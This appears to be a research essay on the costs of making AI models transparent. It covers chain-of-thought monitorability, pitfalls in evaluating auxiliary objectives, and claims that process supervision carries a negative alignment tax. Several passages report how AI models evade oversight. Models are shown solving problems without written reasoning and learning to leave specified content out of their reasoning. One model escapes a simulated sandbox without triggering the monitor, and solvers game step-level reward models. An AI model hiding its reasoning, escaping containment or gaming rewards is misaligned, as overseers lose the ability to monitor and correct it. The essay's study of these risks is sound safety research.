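OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning reveals more. But the small model uses more compute to produce its answers. OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax, which is a kind of alignment tax.

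The tax depends on how much smaller the model is and how much longer it has to reason. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the smaller model has a quarter of the parameters and writes six times as many tokens, it needs 6/4 = 1.5 times the compute, a tax of 50%. If it writes only four times as many, the tax is zero by this estimate, although the user still waits for a longer answer.

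OpenAI found the trade-off by comparing models and reasoning settings, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model to reason for longer. The length control in the programming experiment suggests that extra words alone would help little. Longer reasoning probably helps when the model needs it to solve the problem, because the text then has to contain steps that affect the answer.

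*Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these results, describes another option of asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them. This improves monitoring without changing the original answer. Like a translation, though, the follow-up comes after the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Models that need less written reasoning

All the methods that shape reasoning text work best when a model has to write down its reasoning to solve the problem. By December 2026, frontier models could do much more without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

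In one of the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to better pretraining. Models that predict text more accurately can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence that prediction accuracy correlates strongly with this ability. Progress on the main task of pretraining can therefore reduce transparency even without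 an auxiliary objective.

This could make the legibility tax misleading. A model that solves a problem internally can write whatever explanation earns the most reward, because its answer no longer depends on the text. The measured tax might then fall to zero while the explanation reflects less and less of how the model reached its answer. The informativeness reward wouldn't solve this. If the model gives the same answer with the same confidence after every sample of reasoning, every sample earns zero reward, including the better explanations.

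Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at following instructions about their reasoning text. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave the models explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

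Monitors that see only a model's actions cannot fully replace readable reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can do, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 notes that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and that the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

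## How evaluations miss a cost or invent a benefit

Developers usually judge an auxiliary objective's effect on the main task by loss or accuracy on in-distribution data. A model can match its baseline on that data and still be worse, or better, at other things people want from it. An unfair comparison can also make the objective seem to help or hurt for reasons unrelated to transparency.

### Equal loss, different abilities

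In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known probabilistic rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained two transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in masked tokens. One was trained on the ordinary loss alone, and the other with an extra objective designed to make the model worse at later tasks without raising its loss. They froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its activations to recover the grammatical categories behind each sentence.

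| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A accuracy (%) | Task B accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| With the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The loss differed by 0.002, but accuracy on both tasks differed by about seven points. The last row is for an imaginary model whose activations are the correct probabilities of the missing token. It has a perfect loss but the least useful activations of the three. Loss depends only on a model's predictions, while performance on a new task also depends on how the model represents its input. Many transparency objectives change that representation.

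The team links the gap to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters move slightly. They proved that, under some assumptions, ordinary training keeps drifting towards flatter solutions after the loss has reached its minimum. The model with the extra objective ended at a much sharper solution, with a total curvature of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the model trained without it. An auxiliary loss meant to be useful might also disturb this drift, but the experiment doesn't test that. It used simplified text and an objective built to do harm, so it shows that an extra objective can do harm that a comparison of losses misses, but not how often this happens.

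More recent work suggests that loss is a good guide to capabilities under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, tuning, architecture or tokenizer. That list doesn't include adding an auxiliary loss. Concept labels also give the model information that the baseline never gets, so the training data may not count as the same.

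Loss predicts performance less reliably on individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a question-answering task, when loss was measured on web text, models trained on one web corpus looked better than models trained on another at the same loss. The order reversed when loss was measured on code. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) also describes settings in which pretraining loss alone fails to predict later performance.

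These findings are compatible, because performance on a task may depend on loss alone and still follow an irregular curve. A transparency objective that raises the loss by 1% could therefore leave one task unharmed and badly hurt another whose performance changes sharply near that loss. A higher loss can also exaggerate the harm, as it did for the multi-token models, which predicted text worse but solved slightly more programming problems.

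### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution accuracy can miss both gains and losses on other data. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) studied explanation regularization, which trains a classifier to rely on the words that people consider important. People mark the words in each training example that support the correct answer. A program estimates how much each word influenced the model, and the auxiliary loss grows with the mismatch between these estimates and the human marks. The team wanted better performance, but the method resembles a transparency objective because a model that relies on sensible words is easier to check.

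The researchers trained models to label short film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on held-out reviews of the same kind and on three unfamiliar collections. They combined three ways of estimating a word's influence with six ways of measuring the mismatch, and trained a model three times with each of the 18 combinations. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the baseline and three of the combinations.

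| Explanation loss | Short film reviews (familiar) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient-based influence, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Gradient-based influence, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Learned influence, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

All 18 combinations scored between 93.8% and 94.9% on familiar reviews, but their scores on the long film reviews ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%. Testing only on familiar reviews would have missed a possible gain of six points and a possible loss of fifteen.

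Some of this range is due to chance. Without an explanation loss, accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. Joshi and colleagues list the absolute-error version among those with statistically significant gains on unfamiliar data, but their reported averages and standard deviations give a t statistic of only about 1.4 for its gain on long film reviews. With so few runs, a one-sided test needs about 2.8 for significance. They also tested only for improvement, so even a large, consistent drop would have counted as "not significant".

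The evidence is stronger for a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the ranking version raised macro-F1 from 76.2 to 79.1 on familiar data and from 46.2 to 55.3 on unfamiliar data. The same version had done worse than the baseline on all three unfamiliar review collections, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

A general list of positive and negative words worked about as well as the marks on individual reviews. With the list, the absolute-error version scored 95.8% on the long film reviews. Part of any gain may therefore come from extra knowledge about vocabulary, and a smaller part from making the model reason more like a person.

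*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same extra information can have opposite effects depending on how a model uses it. One task was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from a series of satellite measurements. The labelled training data came from outside Africa, and data from Africa served as the unfamiliar test set. The team either gave the model climate data as an extra input or first trained it to predict the climate data from the satellite measurements. A second task was to recognize cropland in satellite images, with familiar data from three US states and unfamiliar data from two others. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

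| Use of the extra information | Land cover, familiar | Land cover, unfamiliar | Cropland, familiar | Cropland, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.9 | 58.3 | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| As an input | 76.6 | 54.8 | 95.3 | 84.2 |
| As a prediction target | 72.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
| Both, in stages | 77.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 | 91.9 |

On land cover, test results on familiar data would lead you to use the climate data as an input and not as a target. In Africa, using them as a target works better. A model that receives climate as an input can learn a link between climate and vegetation that doesn't hold on another continent. A model that has to predict climate learns features of the satellite data that are useful for both tasks, and its final answer doesn't depend on the climate data. For linear models, the team proved that using auxiliary information as a target does at least as well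 on average as ignoring it, however the inputs change. The staged method uses the input model to label additional familiar examples, then trains the target model on them.

This result supports auxiliary prediction less than it appears to, because the target version also trained on African satellite and climate data without land-cover labels. In a smaller experiment, accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when this first stage used only non-African data and 59.3% when it used only African data. A transparency objective normally trains on the same inputs as the main task, so it might not bring this gain. The trade-off also didn't appear on a third task, classifying photographs of celebrities, where both uses of the extra information improved accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images.

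### Saturated benchmarks and untuned baselines

A benchmark can't reveal harm to the main task if every model already scores close to the maximum, as on the digit task used to test self-prediction. Suppose a baseline gets 99.5% of 10,000 test images right, which leaves 50 errors. A transparency objective that causes 20% more errors adds ten, lowering accuracy to 99.4%. That drop looks harmless, and it is within the chance variation of a test of this size. Reporting error counts helps, but a harder test helps more. A test that is too hard can also hide harm, because a model that already scores near chance can't get much worse.

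Poor tuning can create an apparent cost or benefit. Lourie and colleagues trained small language models with many randomly chosen settings, such as learning rates, and tried to recover the smooth relationship between model size and loss. With four settings per size, no relationship was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate it reliably. With 64 the relationship was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and the estimate became accurate only with 256. Few studies of transparency objectives tune their baselines nearly this much.

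Small models are the most sensitive to training settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a fraction p of settings come that close, the chance that at least one of n random settings does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the smaller model, this is 8% with one setting, 28% with four and 73% with sixteen. A team that tries sixteen settings for the transparency model but only one for the baseline will therefore often find a benefit that isn't there. If the team instead tunes the baseline and copies its settings to the transparency model, it may wrongly conclude that the auxiliary loss hurts the main task, because that loss can change the best learning rate.

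Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect, even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of six runs scores on average about 0.5 points higher than a single run of the same method.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm of a comparison is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

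where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.4, n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.16/0.25 ≈ 10. The formula treats σ as known. When researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, they need about eleven.

| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting a 0.5-point difference | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
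| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 41% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 75% | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 97% | 0.4 points |

An evaluation with three runs per arm would miss a real drop of half a point almost four times out of five. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore likely whether or not the drop exists. If the two arms had equal averages, a typical 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to +0.9 points. To claim that a transparency objective lowers performance by less than half a point, a researcher needs an interval that lies entirely above −0.5.

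Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation itself. In *GlucoPRISM*, Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained a model of blood-sugar readings from three random starting points and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in its average score. With six starting points, the estimate was 0.53. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a plan based on the first estimate would call for about one twelfth as many runs as a plan based on the second.

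Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing them, so that the model with the auxiliary loss and its baseline start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be for unpaired runs, so about half as many runs are enough.

### Unequal compute and parameters

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Language-model loss has a floor, E, set by how unpredictable the text is, and the loss above that floor is called reducible. Lourie and colleagues use a standard formula in which loss is E plus two terms, one that shrinks as a power of the number of parameters and one that shrinks as a power of the amount of data. If compute C is split optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−b). If the powers for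 parameters and data were both 0.1, b would be 0.05.

A model whose reducible loss is a fraction r higher than the baseline's needs (1 + r)^(1/b) times the compute to match it. For r = 1%, that is 22% more compute at b = 0.05, as in the earlier alignment tax example, but only 10% more at b = 0.1.

Published comparisons usually give the total loss, which includes the floor, so making up for a given percentage increase takes more compute than it would if the floor were zero. Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.5 and the floor is 1.7. A total loss 1% higher is 2.525, which raises the part above the floor from 0.8 to 0.825, or by 3.1%. Making up for that takes (0.825/0.8)^20 ≈ 1.85 times the compute. Estimates of the floor are often uncertain, so estimates of the extra compute will be too.

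A comparison at equal numbers of training steps leaves out the extra compute that the auxiliary loss uses. If the auxiliary loss adds 20% to the compute for each step, then by the same arithmetic the baseline could have used that compute to lower its reducible loss by about 0.9%.

Parameter counts have a similar problem because helper networks may exist only during training. During training, Dukre and colleagues' model has 11.9% more parameters than the model it builds on, but the finished version uses 29.7% fewer. A comparison should report both numbers.

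### Several changes at once

The blood-sugar study also shows how hard it can be to attribute a drop in performance to a particular objective. The model turns a day of readings from a wearable sensor into 128 numbers. Auxiliary losses assign 64 of them to lasting traits of the person, 48 to what happened that day, and 16 to the type of sensor. Like concept supervision, this gives each group of numbers a meaning in advance, but the aim was to let developers remove the sensor's influence when applying the model to new groups of patients. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the frozen model to predict conditions such as diabetes risk.

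The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 50. One experiment compared two model sizes, with three runs for each entry in the table.

| Training | Original size | About five times the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the auxiliary losses | 65.85 | 65.17 |
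| With the auxiliary losses at full weight | 60.57 | 57.94 |
| Groups fitted afterwards to a frozen model | 65.53 | 65.78 |

Joint training at full weight lowered the score by 5.3 points in the original model and 7.2 in the larger one, drops too large to attribute to chance. The main training loss also rose during joint training, from 0.049 to 0.146, while a run without the auxiliary losses ended at 0.018. These results suggest that the objectives competed and that extra capacity didn't solve the problem.

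Dukre and colleagues warn that the switches that turned on the auxiliary objectives also changed other regularization, so the runs compare whole training configurations rather than isolated losses. They also didn't measure gradient directions, so the runs don't establish gradient interference. They did rule out simulated readings from a second sensor as an explanation, because training on those readings without the auxiliary losses made no difference.

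The finished model weights four of its auxiliary losses at only 0.1 or 0.2 and scores 68.0, about two points above the model it builds on. The same general approach can thus look harmful or helpful. Other training details also changed, so the lower weights may not explain the whole reversal.

In a later, better-controlled experiment, the team removed one objective at a time and kept the data, initial parameters and number of updates the same. They dropped the 16 sensor numbers and measured how well classifiers trained on one group of patients worked on another.

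| Objectives used | Transfer AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 71.8 |
| All except the loss that aligns readings from different sensors | 65.1 |
| All except that alignment loss and the loss for identifying the sensor | 67.0 |

Removing the alignment loss lowered performance by 6.7 points, but removing both losses lowered it by only 4.8. Training the model to identify the sensor may hurt performance unless the alignment loss is also present, although the difference between these two results could partly be chance. Removing one objective at a time measures its effect only when all the others are present. To separate the effects of two objectives that interact, researchers need to test all four combinations, but results for the alignment loss without sensor identification are missing here.

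Averaging over test sets can also make a narrow benefit look general. In the main experiment, dropping the 16 sensor numbers raised average transfer AUROC from 68.75 to 73.57 across twelve pairings of condition, training group and test group. The gain averaged 14.1 points in four pairings whose test group had worn two types of sensor, and 0.2 points in the other eight. In-distribution tests, within a single group of patients, showed almost no difference (67.9 against 68.0).

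### Testing transparency as well as performance

Measures of transparency can fail on unfamiliar data too. Suppose that in one hospital, most x-rays showing bone spurs come from the same scanner. A "bone spur" unit that detects the scanner's image noise might agree with the labels 90% of the time there. In a hospital where scanners and bone spurs are unrelated, it would be right no more often than chance. The concept score would have improved only on familiar data, and a doctor relying on the unit elsewhere would be worse off than with no explanation. ER-Test wouldn't catch this because its tests on unfamiliar data score the model's predictions, not its explanations.

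The blood-sugar model's groups of numbers are also less separate than their names suggest. By one statistical measure, the sensor group was nearly independent of the other two. But when the same people wore two types of sensor on the same day, a linear classifier could identify the sensor from the 112 numbers outside the sensor group, with an AUROC of 99.97. In a separate group of 9,303 people, each of the three groups of numbers predicted which sensor variant a person wore, with AUROCs of 83 to 85. This second result is weaker evidence because different people wore the two variants.

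A minimal evaluation would address these problems as follows:

1. **Set the target in advance.** Choose the smallest cost that would matter and calculate the number of runs needed to detect it.
2. **Train three versions.** These are a baseline with λ = 0, a model with the transparency objective, and a model with a control objective. Give each the same tuning budget and total compute, and change nothing else.
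3. **Try several auxiliary weights.** Choose among them on validation data, and keep the test data for the final comparison.
4. **Test the main task broadly.** Report loss, performance on several tasks with room to improve or decline, and performance on unfamiliar data, with each result shown separately.
5. **Test transparency on the same models.** Use a measure that training didn't optimize, such as whether people can predict the model's errors, and include unfamiliar data.
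6. **Report differences with confidence intervals.** Convert any difference in loss into compute, and state the assumed exponent and floor.

A control objective that shuffles the targets between examples may disturb training more than the real objective does, because shuffling keeps the targets' size and distribution but makes them impossible to predict. A fairer control might be to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, which the model can learn but which have no meaning for a person. Researchers should adjust the control until its gradients in the shared parameters are about as large as those of the transparency objective.

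| Transparency objective against baseline | Control against baseline | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Equally better | Any extra prediction task of this kind helps |
| Better | No different | The content of the transparency objective helps |
| Worse | Equally worse | Any extra objective of this size does harm |
| Worse | No different | The content of the transparency objective does harm |

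Controls can improve evaluation as well as training. A classifier with fewer inputs may do better because it overfits less, so Dukre and colleagues compared the numbers assigned to lasting traits with the same number of random and standard statistical summaries. The classifier scored 3.3 and 8.7 points higher with the trait numbers, which having fewer inputs can't explain.

With eleven runs for each version, this protocol takes 33 training runs in addition to tuning. That is practical for small models, since models with 4 million parameters trained in under an hour on one GPU in Lourie and colleagues' experiments. It is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Developers can instead continue training from one partly trained checkpoint, with and without the objective, as Guide Labs did with its steering losses. Because the two branches share most of their training, the comparison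 takes less compute and varies less by chance, but it can't detect harm that an objective would do early in training.

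## The claim that transparency objectives have a negative alignment tax

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) reports that process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. OpenAI also argues that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, because it rewards steps that people endorse. In the experiment behind the negative alignment tax claim, feedback on steps made a second model better at choosing among finished solutions. The experiment didn't test whether the model that wrote the solutions became easier to follow.

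### The 2023 experiment

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used a fixed model from the GPT-4 family to write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A separate reward model scored the solutions, and the team checked whether the highest-scoring solution to each problem had the right final answer.

The process-supervised reward model scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying these probabilities. A five-step solution with a probability of 0.95 for every step scores 0.77. If one step gets 0.2 instead, the score falls to 0.16. The outcome-supervised reward model estimates only whether the whole solution is correct. Majority voting needs no reward model and picks the most common final answer.

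| Method of choosing | MATH problems solved (%) | Recent exam questions solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Majority voting | 69.6 | 61.3 |

The exams covered calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 234 questions and 100 solutions to each. The exams came out after the team had compiled the pretraining data, so the models can't have memorized them. But part of the process-supervised model's lead over the outcome-supervised model comes from a weak baseline, because the outcome-supervised model did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics. The process-supervised model beat majority voting by 4 to 8 points in those subjects and by 20 points in competition mathematics.

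The comparison also doesn't account for a large difference in human labelling effort. People labelled about 800,000 steps for the process-supervised model, whereas a program could check the final answers for the outcome-supervised model. The outcome-supervised model also learned from about ten times as many solutions, and the labelled steps came mostly from convincing wrong solutions, which the team selected as the most informative.

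To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment using models with about 200 times less pretraining compute. They trained reward models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process-supervised model. Some were trained on a label for each step, and others only on whether the large model accepted the whole solution. Step labels gave better results for every amount of data tested.

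This is close to a control objective, and it suggests that the benefit comes from knowing where a solution goes wrong. If a ten-step solution is labeled only as wrong, a reward model has to infer which step caused the error. A label on step seven identifies it directly. The advantage therefore comes from extra information about correctness, much as concept labels can improve a classifier whether or not anyone reads the concepts.

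The team didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so its reasoning was equally readable in both arms of the comparison. The process-supervised reward model may still have picked solutions with fewer mistaken steps. A forum discussion of the announcement, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, includes the objection that the experiments are about capabilities and relate to safety only by analogy.

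### Rewarding steps during training

Using a reward model to train the solver is harder than using it to choose among solutions, because the solver can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek tried this while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three difficulties:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale well.
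- The solver learns to get high scores without reasoning correctly, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training.

DeepSeek found step-level reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, which agrees with the 2023 result, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was too small to justify the extra compute. The company cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. But R1, trained without a step-level reward model, solved 79.8% of problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, versus 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, so strong mathematical reasoning doesn't require one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to programs being able to check answers in mathematics and code, and notes that outcome rewards may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing.

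Researchers are still trying to improve these reward models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, say the models' scores are often noisy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines scarce step labels with more plentiful outcome labels and reports consistent improvements over other step-level reward models. Such improvements don't show whether step rewards beat outcome rewards given equal resources.

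A program can also check the steps, which avoids a learned reward model but works only where the program has something to check them against. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The process reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the validity of the reasoning on 45 of them, counting reasoning as valid if it contained no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

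| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |

The process reward alone raised accuracy by ten points, but valid reasoning became less common. The abstract describes the effect on reasoning as an improvement, contrary to the team's own measurements. A model can match many of the expected calculations and still write an argument that repeats or contradicts itself.

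The mixture with 10% outcome reward is a better candidate for a negative tax, since both accuracy and validity were higher than with the outcome reward alone. But the evidence is thin, because the validity scores of 60% and 40% correspond to 27 and 18 solutions, and Palandye and colleagues report a single result for each reward. The reference steps also gave the model information that the outcome reward didn't use. A mixture with only 10% process reward scored 49.3%, below the outcome reward alone, so mixing the rewards doesn't always improve the score.

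Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, used chess, where a strong chess program can check the claims in a model's analysis as well as its final move. They first taught models to write their analysis in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, the chance of winning after each one and the likely continuation. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for correct claims as well as for choosing the best move, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim it most often got wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

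| Training | Best move chosen (%) | Error in stated chance of winning | Conclusion matches analysis (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format training only | 21.2 | 0.310 | 96.1 |
| Then outcome reward | 53.4 | 0.452 | 72.1 |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 53.6 | 0.218 | 97.8 |

Outcome training more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis less reliable. Adding the claim rewards reversed that damage without a measurable loss of accuracy. The 0.2-point difference in accuracy is far too small to count as a gain, since the test positions came from about 1,000 puzzles. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school mathematics. Developers can therefore sometimes make reasoning more reliable with little or no loss of accuracy, which is valuable even without a negative tax.

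### AE Studio's case and the replies

AE Studio, a company whose researchers took part in the self-prediction experiments, made a broader case for negative alignment taxes in 2024. It argued that commercial pressure will keep pushing developers to build more powerful AI, so safety methods have the best chance of adoption if they also make models more capable. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people prefer. RLHF makes models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text and also much more useful. AE Studio pointed out that even companies with little interest in safety use it, presumably because they can't compete without it.

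The most serious objection is that the gain comes from training models to be helpful, not from training them to be safe. If the people comparing answers considered only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable. Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks before RLHF, 70% after training for helpfulness alone, and 68% after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined training has a negative tax of 28 points compared with the original model, but a positive tax of two points compared with training for helpfulness alone.

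The second comparison isolates the effect of safety training. AE Studio's evidence was of the first kind, comparing GPT-4 with its base model. AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability depending on how developers use them, while others, including RLHF, inherently improve both. But classifying RLHF this way doesn't show what would happen if developers removed its harmlessness training.

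Another objection is that safety and transparency measures can require extra compute when the model runs. For example, an AI agent might predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action would be effective could improve its performance, but checking whether it would also be ethical takes more time. Thinking ahead may be worth the extra compute while the ethical check still carries a small alignment tax. The same applies to a model that uses compute to explain an answer it has already found.

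A third criticism is about opportunity cost. If a developer could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere, the safety method has a positive tax even if it improves the model. Also, a method that makes models more capable on average does not necessarily make a safe advanced system as cheap to build as a dangerous one.

AE Studio also cited o1 as evidence that rewarding reasoning steps, known as process supervision, improves both capability and safety. One reply noted that OpenAI had not disclosed in its public documentation whether it trained o1 this way, so o1's performance isn't evidence for the method. RLHF, whatever its alignment tax, isn't a transparency objective, because it rewards answers that people like, which may not reveal how the model reached them.

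### What the claim requires

For a transparency objective to have a negative alignment tax, four things have to be true:

1. **The objective makes the model more transparent.** This needs a measure that training didn't reward, whereas the chess experiment measured the same kinds of claim that it rewarded. As *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out, written reasoning also need not reflect the computation behind an answer, so even accurate claims may not explain the model's choice.
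2. **The main task improves on a well-tuned baseline at equal total cost.** The cost includes labels, helper models, extra training compute and extra time in use.
3. **A control objective doesn't give the same gain.** Otherwise, the developer could get the improvement from a meaningless prediction task and would have no reason to choose the transparent version.
4. **The gain survives in larger models and on unfamiliar data.** Gains from regularization, for instance, may disappear with more data.

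If only the first condition fails, the objective is just a way to improve capability. If the second fails but the others hold, the objective has a tax of zero or more but may still be worth using. The protocol in the previous section can test the first three conditions, and repeating it at several model sizes and on unfamiliar data would test the fourth.

None of the best-known examples meets all four conditions. The 2023 experiment included a good control and a test on new questions, but it didn't measure transparency or count the cost of labels. Self-prediction slightly improved accuracy on one of three tasks, but there was no control objective. Steerling-8B has no matched baseline, and the prover-verifier game led to lower accuracy than training for correctness alone.

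*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other. The claim that they improve together requires the same measurements.

### No measurable cost and a benefit

Finding no significant drop in performance doesn't establish a negative tax. The table shows which conclusion each confidence interval for the difference from the baseline supports, if the developer has decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to one point.

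| 95% interval for the difference (points) | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| +1 to +4 | The objective improves performance |
| −0.5 to +2 | Any loss is tolerable, but a benefit is unproven |
| −0.8 to −0.2 | There is a real loss, but a tolerable one |
| −3 to +3 | The experiment can't tell |

Only the top row supports a negative tax, and only if the costs were equal.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* applies this reasoning to preference training. Before the main experiment, the researcher set a rule for judging whether performance had stayed the same. The 90% confidence interval had to lie within a five-point margin, both when calculated across eight training runs and when calculated across test questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within five points of the baseline.

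Information extraction passed, with an average change of −0.55 points. Producing structured data failed because the interval across questions extended beyond the margin, although the average change of −3.52 points was inside it.

The same paper describes how a scoring rule can make an alignment tax appear where there is none. Partway through training, the models began to write section labels as "1" instead of "Item 1". Average extraction accuracy was 61.6% with a scorer that required an exact match, but 98.8% with one that accepted both forms. Transparency objectives often change how a model writes, so measurements of their tax are especially prone to this kind of error.

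### A geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical definition of the tax. It treats safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's activations. Let v be the direction in which safety increases fastest and c the direction in which capability increases fastest, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Alignment training moves the activations by a step δ of length at most B. The resulting changes are

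ΔS = v · δ (safety) and ΔC = c · δ (capability)

A full step straight towards safety, δ = Bv, raises safety by B and changes capability by B cos α. Capability therefore rises, making the tax negative relative to leaving the model alone, only if α is less than 90 degrees. Capability stays the same at 90 degrees and falls at larger angles.

A developer can also step in other directions. For a chosen change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

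ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

With capability held fixed, this becomes B sin α. Young also defines a tax rate τ, which for a single capability equals cos² α.

| Angle α | Change in capability from a step towards safety | Tax rate τ | Largest safety gain with capability fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | +B | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.25 | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.25 | 0.87B |
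| 180° | −B | 1 | 0 |

At α = 0, Young's equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability, which is the strongest possible negative tax. Young nevertheless describes α = 0 as the hard case, in which the trade-off is unavoidable and gains in safety reduce capability almost one for one. In the equation, the one-for-one loss occurs at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC.

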